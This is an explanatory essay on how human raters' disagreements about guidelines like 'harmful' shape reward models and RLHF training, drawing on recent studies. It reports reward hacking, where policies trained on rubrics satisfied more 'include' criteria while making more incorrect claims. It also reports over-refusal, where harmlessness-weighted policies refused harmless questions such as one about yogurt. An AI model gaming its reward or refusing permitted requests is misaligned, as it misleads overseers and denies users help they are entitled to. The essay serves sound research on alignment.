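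Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show this in reward models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained pairs of reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. They then had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

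With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models that started from a third model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. The experiment is relevant because one-word answers are far from ordinary responses and few of the comparisons can have addressed the greatest thing ever. When the raters' choices provide little information about a question, the reward model's answer comes from its starting model, and the raters cannot control that answer even if they agree perfectly.

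### Where optimisation takes the policy

If new responses resembled the old ones, rare disagreements would stay rare. Reinforcement learning changes which responses the policy writes, however, and it favours those with high scores. In the standard theory, the ideal trained policy writes response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀(y|x) is the starting policy's probability of writing y, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

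Suppose a guideline's author considers humiliating jokes harmful, but a rater objects only to jokes that contain insults. Every humiliating joke in the training data contains an insult, so the rater makes the same choices the author would have made. The starting policy writes a polite but humiliating joke once in 1,000 responses. The reward model has learned to reward jokes and penalize insults, and it scores this joke eight points above every other response. With β = 1, training multiplies the joke's relative probability by exp(8), or about 2,981, and the policy now writes such jokes about 75% of the time. Eight points is a big lead, and actual training usually stops short of the ideal policy, but the example shows how a disagreement that never appeared in the data can affect most of what the policy writes.

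*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the general problem with a formula for the reward, αq + (1 − α)s. Here q is how acceptable a response really is, s is some other feature that the preference data happen to reward, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on q. In the example of the jokes, s would be the absence of insults. If q and s are correlated in training but not later, optimising the reward can make the policy's responses less acceptable than they were to begin with.

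*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that optimisation most magnifies disagreements about the highest-scoring responses. Their analysis assumes that true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the reward model may put some responses in the wrong order. A response's importance grows exponentially with its score, so with β = 0.2, a response at the top counts about 148 times as much as one at the bottom. They calculate that a reward model that ranks only the best 10% correctly can still guide training almost as well as a perfect one, provided that the policy moves far enough from its starting point.

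When a developer checks raters on a random batch, much of the measured agreement may therefore come from pairs with one obviously bad response, which matter least once training is under way. Agreement on pairs of good responses would be more informative. However, Zhang and colleagues assume that responses of equal quality always get equal scores. This assumption excludes cases like the polite humiliating joke, which scores far above other responses that the author would consider just as harmful. So their result applies better to mistakes about order along a single scale than to differences in weighting.

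Agreement on detailed criteria doesn't solve the problem if the criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that about 90% of the reward weight in the rubrics it analyses went to criteria for including something in the response. Training raised the share of these criteria that responses satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria satisfied fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The responses also became longer and made more incorrect claims. These are correlations, but they are consistent with a policy improving on every point the judges agree about while getting worse on points the rubric barely covers.

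Eisenstein and colleagues provide more direct evidence that disagreement grows during training. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, varying only the random seeds. The models' accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same, averaging 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points for the largest models on the helpfulness task. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. On a summarisation task, the models also agreed less about how to rank a policy's outputs after reinforcement learning than before it. This drop in agreement is stronger evidence than the different picks, because two models that are each right 69% of the time can be wrong about different pairs, so they may have disagreed from the start.

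Lee and colleagues found that two reward models could give the same response scores of opposite sign. When they trained policies to put most of the weight on harmlessness, the policies refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised them. The problem didn't arise on another set of prompts, which were harmful and which the policies were right to refuse. A developer who compared the two reward models only on harmful requests might conclude that they measured much the same thing. The size of a mismatch depends on the cases being compared, and the relevant cases include whatever the policy learns to write.

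One remedy, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard but slow and expensive, is to periodically collect new comparisons of the current policy's own responses. Raters would then see the polite humiliating jokes, and the author could find out that some raters see nothing wrong with them.

### Must concepts come first?

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* that an AI system can't learn what people value unless it first works out the concepts they use to understand a situation. For example, someone standing in a bike lane probably doesn't want a bicycle to hit them, and may just not have noticed that it's a bike lane. On their view, a developer can't just make choices match and ignore the concepts behind them.

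Rane and colleagues' formal setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches a person act and infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour. The observer normally assumes that the person plans with T, a correct model of how the world works. The researchers instead let the person plan with a simplified version, T̃, which they call a construal. Their observer infers the reward function and the construal together from the person's path.

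The tests used simple mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks have light blue notches that a person can walk through, but not everyone notices them. In the hardest scenario, the person prefers the pink goal but doesn't know about the notches. In two of the three mazes, the only way to reach pink is through a notch, so the person goes to yellow. An observer that assumed the person understood the maze correctly inferred, confidently and wrongly, that the person preferred yellow. The observer that also considered different construals of the maze correctly inferred a preference for pink.

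Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest scenario, 70% correctly inferred that the person preferred pink, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's judgements correlated at 0.970 with those of the observer that considered construals, and at 0.757 with those of the other observer. These correlations rest on only four scenarios, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The instructions had told participants that some people might not pay attention to the notches, and that a goal might then seem inaccessible. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information when they are given it, but doesn't show whether they would think of it themselves.

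The mazes support the argument about new cases more than they contradict the argument about choices. When pink can be reached only through a notch, someone who prefers yellow and someone who prefers pink but misses the notch take the same path. No amount of data from those mazes would distinguish them, and an observer who only wanted to predict paths through similar mazes wouldn't need to. The difference matters when there is an open path to pink. Similarly, a rater might choose a clear medical answer without noticing that it gives the wrong dose. The label would look like approval of the dose, and a reward model may generalise from it as if it were.

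The person in the maze may also not lack a concept, since they understand what a passage is and just failed to notice one. Many of the paper's other examples, such as a driver who doesn't see a car in the blind spot, also involve missing information. These examples show that an observer needs to know what people believe about a situation, which is important but different from knowing what they mean by a word.

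Nor does the formal argument require identical concepts. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much worse the observer can do by ignoring the construal:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward for a single step, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The limit shrinks in proportion to the mismatch, so a close enough construal guarantees a small gap, but how close it must be depends on the task. If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.9, a mismatch of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.9, out of a maximum total reward of 10. If γ is 0.99, the same mismatch allows a gap of up to 99, out of a maximum of 100.

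The formula uses the largest difference at any single step, not the average. The person who misses the notches is right about nearly every square in the maze, so by any overall measure their picture of it is very similar to the true one. But they are completely wrong about a few squares, and those squares determine which goal they can reach. Abreu Zavaleta's example of the two houses shows the same weakness in accounts of communication based on similarity.

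*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) accepts that people's concepts can differ. One person may associate the word "apple" with a sweet red fruit and another with a tart green one, and they can still talk about apples. The paper's stated goal is for people to communicate with AI systems as effectively as they do with one another, which requires only "sufficiently shared meaning". *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) takes a similar position on people who work with AI tools. In its account, collaborators need concepts that are close enough for the task, and a slight disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than a large one about peripheral associations.

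Rane and colleagues argue that using words correctly doesn't prove that a system shares our concepts. They cite Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit goes by, where nothing the speaker does will show whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". But if no behaviour could distinguish two readings, no label could either, and the difference would be irrelevant to training. Developers should worry about readings that will lead to different labels in future cases.

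In a better example of theirs, a young child watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a tall glass and a wide one, and still thinks the tall glass holds more. Both may want fair shares, but they will disagree about whether the shares are fair. If they had only ever used identical glasses, they would have agreed every time, and the adult would have had no reason to suspect that they judged shares differently. Asking the child why the shares were fair might have revealed this. Similarly, a developer could ask raters to explain some of the choices they agree on, because their explanations may differ even if no response in the data has yet made their labels differ.

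## How human raters apply written guidelines

### Defined and undefined harm

OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's raters partly specified what "harmful" meant. The version for the final evaluations, which Ouyang and colleagues reproduce, defined a harmless output as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, no damage to property or the environment, and no harm to institutions that people depend on. It defined "helpful" as following the user's intention and "truthful" as accurate and not misleading, and gave examples for each definition.

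The instructions also told raters how to weigh these qualities against one another. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness. Raters were to prefer the more helpful output only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task wasn't in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. Raters who agree on what "harmful" means may still weigh harm differently, and this rule addresses that difference. But raters also need cutoffs for "much", "slightly" and "high-stakes", and the passage ends by telling them to use their best judgment.

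OpenAI had the same raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data. A contractor could therefore prefer a detailed but risky answer in training and reject it in the final evaluation without changing their mind about how harmful it was. We know why the choice changed in this case because OpenAI changed the written priorities, but we usually don't know why two raters disagree.

OpenAI selected the training contractors partly for agreement with its researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on rankings and on flagging sensitive text. A second group, hired without screening, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training contractors. This comparison gives no evidence that screening for agreement with the researchers made raters agree more with one another, although the two groups may have judged outputs of different difficulty.

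Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach when it collected its helpful-and-harmless data, which Bai, Jones and colleagues describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022). It left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to the crowdworkers' intuitions, and hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for having less control over each label. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of roughly 0.26 if the two options are equally likely.

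Anthropic measured how often workers agreed with researchers (63%), while OpenAI measured how often workers agreed with each other (73%), and the conversations were different too. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's definitions helped. Neither company reported results for the same raters with and without a definition.

All 19 OpenAI raters who answered a survey agreed or strongly agreed that they knew what they were supposed to do. They could be right and still disagree with a colleague on more than a quarter of comparisons. Their confidence also fits Marti and colleagues' finding that people overestimate how many others share their judgements.

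### The same order but different labels

More recent studies have examined harm directly. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) covers harms to disabled people that ordinary safety tests tend to miss, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to find out whether an egg is done. With the help of disabled people, the researchers drew up 12 categories of harm, wrote 175 prompts and collected a response to each from three language models. Four raters with experience of disability scored every prompt for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63. Two of the four then labelled each response as harmful or safe. Agreement on these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged only 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72.

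The two raters gave the same label to 382 of the 525 responses, a raw agreement rate of 72.8%, which is about how often the InstructGPT contractors' choices matched. But most of the matches were on responses that both raters considered safe. Of the 210 responses that at least one rater called harmful, both called only 67 harmful.

The raters' median scores on the 1-to-5 scale ranged from 2 to 4, yet the raters ranked the 12 categories almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. They seem to differ in where they set the cutoffs between scores. If that were the only difference, asking for comparisons instead of labels would remove most of the disagreement.

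There are reasons to doubt that it is. Each category's score is an average over at least ten prompts, which can hide a lot of disagreement about individual prompts. The ranking is also based on judgments of prompts, whereas the low kappa is based on judgments of responses. Two people can agree about how bad pity is but disagree about whether a particular answer is pitying. Kappa was lowest for pity, at 0.09, and for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), at 0.18, though each figure is based on only about 30 responses.

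The correlation of 0.99 is also hard to reconcile with another finding from Kim and colleagues, that each rater gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience of disability. With 12 categories and a correlation that high, two rankings can differ by little more than a swap of two adjacent categories. Perhaps the second finding is about types of disability rather than types of harm.

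A fifth rater, an expert in red teaming (deliberately provoking bad behaviour from a model), settled the 143 disputes and labelled 57 of those responses harmful. The original raters had agreed that another 67 were harmful, so nearly half of the 124 final "harmful" labels depend on how one person applied the word.

### Raters who contradict themselves

Some of this disagreement may come from individual raters being inconsistent. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotations often don't reflect real preferences. They looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one, PRISM, some people had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One person gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

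In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of prompts with similar meanings. For three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

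When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent raters were also more lenient, so their inconsistency did not cancel out as it mostly would have if it had been equally likely to push ratings up or down. The more consistent half of the group gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

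The correlation between consistency and higher harm ratings doesn't prove that careful people see more harm. A habit of giving very high ratings could also produce it, since someone who answers 100 to every prompt is perfectly consistent. Removing the same number of raters at random would also have changed some verdicts. Whatever the explanation, a developer who filters raters for consistency in data like these will also lower the effective threshold for "harmful", perhaps without meaning to. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

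An example from Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that a rater's inconsistency can come from differences in interpretation. A chatbot gave a neutral answer when asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the same person scored that answer 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, and that the score depended on which of these came to mind. If so, the rater was inconsistent because they switched between two standards for a good answer.

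Consistency checks can't detect a rater who consistently uses an unexpected standard. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. All three could repeat their own ratings perfectly, so filtering for consistency would keep all of them and wouldn't remove their disagreement.

### Experts with different standards

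Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found disagreement among three certified psychiatrists who rated 360 language-model responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with a written description of each score. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

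The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, well below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum for fair agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses involving hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least about those involving ADHD.

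Agreement was lowest on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which concerned how clearly a response conveyed the limits of a language model. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A gave a 4. In an interview afterwards, C explained that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

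Krippendorff's alpha for this scale was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance, with one rater scoring high when others scored low. But alpha can be negative even if no raters rank the responses in opposite orders, because it estimates chance agreement by pooling everyone's scores. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, they would agree less often than scores drawn at random from the pool, and alpha would be about −1. A constant gap between raters A and C is enough to explain much of the result.

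Intraclass correlations also tend to be lower when the responses are similar in quality. The psychiatrists' ratings were typically about half a point from their average, a smaller disagreement than a correlation of 0.087 might suggest. But random error can't explain one rater's 332 scores of 2, especially when that rater can state the rule behind them. We can't tell from the study how much random error there was on the other scales, because nobody rated a response twice.

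Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreements to three clinical outlooks. Rater A put safety first, rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and rater C stressed cultural context. The interviews support this, although people can come up with a philosophy to fit ratings they have already given. The evidence from the harm scales is less clear. The researchers say that C rated potential harm highest, in keeping with a stricter outlook, but they also say that 5 was the best score on every scale. If that includes the harm scales, C judged the responses to be safer than A and B did.

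The disagreement about boundaries seems to involve both interpretation and values. A and C have different views about what an AI owes a vulnerable user, and each used those views to fill a gap in the rubric. Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would help, since either A or C would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. Coyne's distinction between raters' roles suggests that whether this is necessary depends on why the developer hired them. If their job is to apply the developer's standard, the rubric can state that a score of 4 requires an explicit reminder, and A can follow it while thinking it unnecessary. If the developer wants to learn what good practice is, a rule like that would hide the study's most useful finding.

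### Disagreements about length and format

In everyday rating work, much of the disagreement has little to do with words like "harmful". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences* (a different team from the one behind *Chasing the Tail*), studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers looked at 100 disagreements from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A disagreement could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

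| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
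| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair of responses, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and the responses were 356 and 53 words long. Raters probably can't tell from a definition of "helpful" which response is better unless the definition includes a rule about length. In another pair, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command prompt. Raters who disagree about this pair may understand the guideline the same way but have different ideas of what the user wanted.

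Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. The first claim seems well supported, at least for these datasets, but the second is less certain because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the raters. If two responses differ mainly in length, raters may have firm, opposing preferences, or they may not care and choose differently each time. Asking the same raters again would distinguish these possibilities.

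Sorting the disagreements by cause also required interpretation. When three of the researchers independently categorised 50 new examples from each dataset, their chance-corrected agreement on the exact set of causes was just under 0.6. This was higher than the raters' agreement about the responses, but the percentages in the table are still rough.

Disagreements about refusals are the most closely related to the meaning of "harmful". They were common in MultiPref and rare in HelpSteer2, so how often raters disagree about harm depends on which prompts a developer collects. A dataset's overall agreement therefore doesn't show how its raters understand "harmful".

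### When more than one answer is reasonable

DisaBench's raters had to label each response harmful or safe, so a rater who found both labels defensible still had to pick one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy, which occurs when the criteria have several valid interpretations, so one person may consider more than one rating correct. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to work out what someone meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. "You'll regret this" is ambiguous, because it could be a threat or a joke about signing up for a marathon. Asking whether it's toxic to mock a politician's haircut is vague, even with full context.

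Suppose 100 raters split evenly over whether a response is harmful. They might disagree, with 50 sure that it is and 50 sure that it isn't. Or they might all agree that the guideline allows either answer, and each pick one at random. The labels would be the same in both cases.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. How much this changes the result depends on β, the probability that someone who chose "safe" would also have accepted "harmful":

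share who accept "harmful" = share who chose "harmful" + β × share who chose "safe"

Suppose 20% of raters chose "harmful", and β is the share of the other raters who would also accept that label. If β is zero, 20% of all raters accept it. If β is 0.3, 44% do (0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.44). A cautious developer who blocks any response that at least 40% of raters could reasonably call harmful would allow this one in the first case and block it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that developers can't find out which case applies by collecting more single answers, unless raters have instructions for what to do when several answers fit. One way is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

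Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of choosing a model judge, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Developers usually choose the judge whose answers best match the single answer each person gave. In the worst case, this led to a judge that performed 31% worse than the one chosen by their method. In an example about toxic comments, the best judge ranked second to last when judges were compared with people's single answers.

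The existing datasets recorded only one answer from each human rater, so the researchers didn't know which other answers the raters would have accepted. They measured β in the model judges, then assumed a range of similar values for people. The experiments therefore show how badly the usual method can fail if people would also have accepted a second answer, but not how often people would have. With the best of the usual agreement measures, the loss was small until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

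InstructGPT's raters could partly express indecision, since the instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties before training the reward model. The middle score for toxicity covered text that was "slightly toxic, or could be considered toxic by some people". A rater could choose it for a mildly rude remark or for one that half of all readers would find vile, and nobody could tell from the score which the rater meant.

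### Finding out why raters disagree

Asking raters the same questions again shows how inconsistent they are, provided that they have forgotten their first answers and the repeated questions are as difficult as the rest. But repetition does not show whether any remaining disagreement between raters comes from different interpretations of the guidelines or different values.

Calibration rounds can help show whether raters differ in interpretation or in values, because explaining a definition should reduce differences in interpretation more. For *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) trained 15 annotators to label memes about COVID-19 as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful. Kappa averaged 0.295 in a trial on 200 memes, about the same as in DisaBench, and rose to 0.695 in the final round. The psychiatrists also had a calibration session,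 but still agreed poorly. The meme annotators may have agreed more because they had no professional standards of their own to give up, though they also practised on far more examples.

The improvement may not have come from the written definition. Pramanick and colleagues define a harmful meme as one with the potential to cause harm, but their guidelines count a meme as harmful only if someone intended harm. A careless joke could meet the first test but not the second. The annotators converged anyway, perhaps by learning from examples how the project used the word. New annotators who got only the text might disagree about whether intent is required. Jafari and colleagues warn that convergence can also be conformity. If a confident rater persuades the others during calibration, agreement will rise even if that rater has misunderstood what the guideline's author meant.

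In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) treated ambiguity and disagreement separately. Their rating tool measured how uncertain each rater was about an item and how much raters differed from one another. If raters were uncertain, the researchers added context, such as the post that an online comment replied to. If raters were confident but disagreed, a new group rated the item, discussed their differences and wrote guidelines for it.

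For the 10% of online comments with the most ambiguous toxicity, context reduced the ambiguity score by 25.7%. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2%. On a less contentious task, rating how similar two words are, the corresponding reductions were 21.4% and 22.2%. These figures may overstate the effects, because the most extreme scores tend to fall when measured again anyway. Still, guidelines helped about half as much with toxicity as with word similarity, as we'd expect if more of the disagreement about toxicity came from values.

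Giving raters context for every comment had the side effect of increasing disagreement by 3.5%. People who know more about a comment may become surer of opposing views. In a simulation, Chen and Zhang found that choosing the remedy to suit each item reduced both kinds of uncertainty among the treated items, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant across the whole set. Developers should find out whether raters are hesitating or disagreeing before rewriting a guideline, because a longer definition of "toxic", for example, won't help a rater who can't tell whether a remark is a joke.

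Written reasons can show differences between raters that scores don't, as the interviews did with Rater C's rule about disclaimers. They are most useful when they imply something about other cases, which the developer can then ask about. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend differential item functioning, a technique from educational testing for finding questions that similar people answer differently depending on which group they belong to. With raters, it could show, for example, that two groups who are equally strict overall rate insults differently. It wouldn't show whether that's because they define harm differently or because they care about insults differently.

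With a word like "harmful", there may be no sharp line between disagreeing about what the word means and disagreeing about values. A rater who thinks hurt feelings don't matter much might say that an insult isn't harmful, which sounds like a claim about the word, or that it is harmful but not seriously so, which sounds like a claim about values. The same attitude could lead to either answer. It can help to ask separate questions, such as "Could this hurt someone's feelings?", "Does the guideline count that as harm?" and "Should the assistant have written it anyway?" If two raters disagree only on the last question, they understand the guideline in the same way, at least in that case.

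A developer could also ask raters to apply one another's standards. Jafari and colleagues didn't try this, but their boundaries scale would suit it well. If Rater A agreed to give high scores only to responses with an explicit disclaimer, and then gave nearly the same scores as Rater C, their earlier disagreement would have been only about which standard to use. If their scores still differed, the two raters might have different ideas of what counts as explicit.

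## How a reward model combines different readings

Developers seldom investigate disagreements closely. They usually pool the raters' choices and train one reward model on all of them. Suppose 60% of raters think "harmful" covers only physical injury and prefer response A to response B, while the other 40% also count humiliation and prefer B. All of them are sure of their answers. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

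The gap would also be 0.41 if all the raters interpreted "harmful" the same way but found the responses so similar that each would pick A only six times out of ten. The guideline's author needs to decide whether humiliation counts as harm only if the raters interpret the word differently, but the scores are the same in both cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together.

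Some developers have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice. The 60/40 split then becomes a win for A, as if the raters had been unanimous.

### Training as an election

With only two responses, the one that most raters prefer gets the higher score, but with three or more, the scores have to fit many comparisons at once, and the majority's favourite may not get the highest score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives the rule that determines which response does. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater is, momentary lapses of judgement, and how the rater interprets the instructions.

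They prove that standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. In an election, a candidate earns a point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower. For a reward model, a response's Borda count is its average win rate:

Borda(a) = the average, over the other responses b, of P(a preferred to b)

The proof relies on the fact that training reaches its lowest loss when, for every response, the model's predicted win rates add up to the same total as the win rates in the data. A higher score improves a response's predicted chances against every rival, so a response with a higher score has a higher predicted total and therefore a higher actual total. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, traces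 the equation between the two totals back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any pair, and a model that can give each response any score. Real training satisfies none of these conditions exactly, and the last may matter most. A neural network computes every score with the same weights, so it can't adjust one score without affecting others. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that a simple reward model, one that scores responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. Borda count would never do this, so an actual reward model's ranking may differ from the one the theorem predicts.

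### How a third response changes the winner

Suppose a user wants to take up cold-water swimming, and raters have to rank three replies from least to most harmful. Reply a mocks the user's body and tells them to stay at home. Reply b is kind and gives careful advice. Reply c is kind but leaves out a safety precaution. The 60% of raters who count only physical injury rank a over b over c, since nobody drowns at home. The 40% who also count humiliation rank b over c over a. These are the win rates:

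| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Reply b | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Reply c | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Reply b has the highest total, so it gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer a to b. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these rates puts b about 0.31 points above a, and a about 1.24 points above c. The reward model would then predict that 58% of raters prefer b to a, when only 40% do. If the developer had left out c, a would have scored 0.41 points above b, even though every rater's opinion of a and b would be the same.

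The result also depends on how often c appears. If the developer draws responses at random for comparison, b beats a only when c makes up more than a fifth of the draws. If the pool contains four versions of a, four of b and one of c, a beats b. Adding two paraphrases of c reverses that result, although nobody thinks c is the best reply. This could easily happen by accident, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone then has to decide how similar responses must be to count as near-duplicates.

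Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the rule again, this time to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Reply a beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it now wins even with c in the pool. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) mentions that a similar result can be reached by reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss so that the scores respect majority preferences.

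Borda count tends to favour compromises, which is an argument for it here, since b is the only reply that no group ranks last. Critics say it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. But when the raters' job is to apply a guideline, the right reply depends on what the guideline's author meant, and neither voting rule takes that into account. If the author meant "harmful" to include humiliation, b should win, and if the author meant only physical injury, a should. The raters' choices are the same in either case, so the reward model will be too. Pooling their choices gives the right answer only if the voting rule happens to favour the reading the author had in mind.

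Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer c to b, b's total would fall to 0.8, c's would rise to 1.0, and a would win with 1.2. A contractor paid to follow instructions has little reason to do this, but a user rating a chatbot's answers might.

### Choices don't show how much is at stake

A vote for a response counts the same whether the rater cares a little or a lot. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, most of whom come from wealthy families. The wealthier students would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The poorer students need the information badly, but there are fewer of them, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

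No method of analysing the same choices can always avoid this problem. Suppose half of the raters think response B is three points better than A, and the other half think it's one point worse. On average, they think B is one point better. Now suppose half think B is one point better and half think it's three points worse, so on average they think B is one point worse. Each rater picks the response they think is better, so the raters split 50/50 in both cases. An algorithm that receives only these choices must produce the same scores both times, so it will be wrong about the average in at least one case.

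Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that standard training does rank responses by average value if hidden context adds noise with the same distribution to each response. That condition may roughly hold for raters who are sometimes tired or careless. It's unlikely to hold for raters who interpret "harmful" differently, because they will disagree about a cruel joke and agree about a recipe for soup. Inconsistency may therefore largely average out in cases where differences in interpretation do not.

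### What reward models do with contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would at least give similar scores to two responses that divide raters evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, which also classified the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and measured the gap between the higher and lower scores on 500 held-out pairs.

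One of the models learned to predict the raters' combined helpfulness scores, which ran from 1 to 5. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The gap averaged 1.22 on contested pairs, rising to 1.34 on those where raters on both sides had strong preferences. Zhang and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry models also treated contested pairs much like agreed ones, even when trained on every rater's choice rather than just the majority's.

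They also tested whether a small gap in reward could identify contested pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would score 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, so using small gaps to find disagreement would have worked slightly worse than chance.

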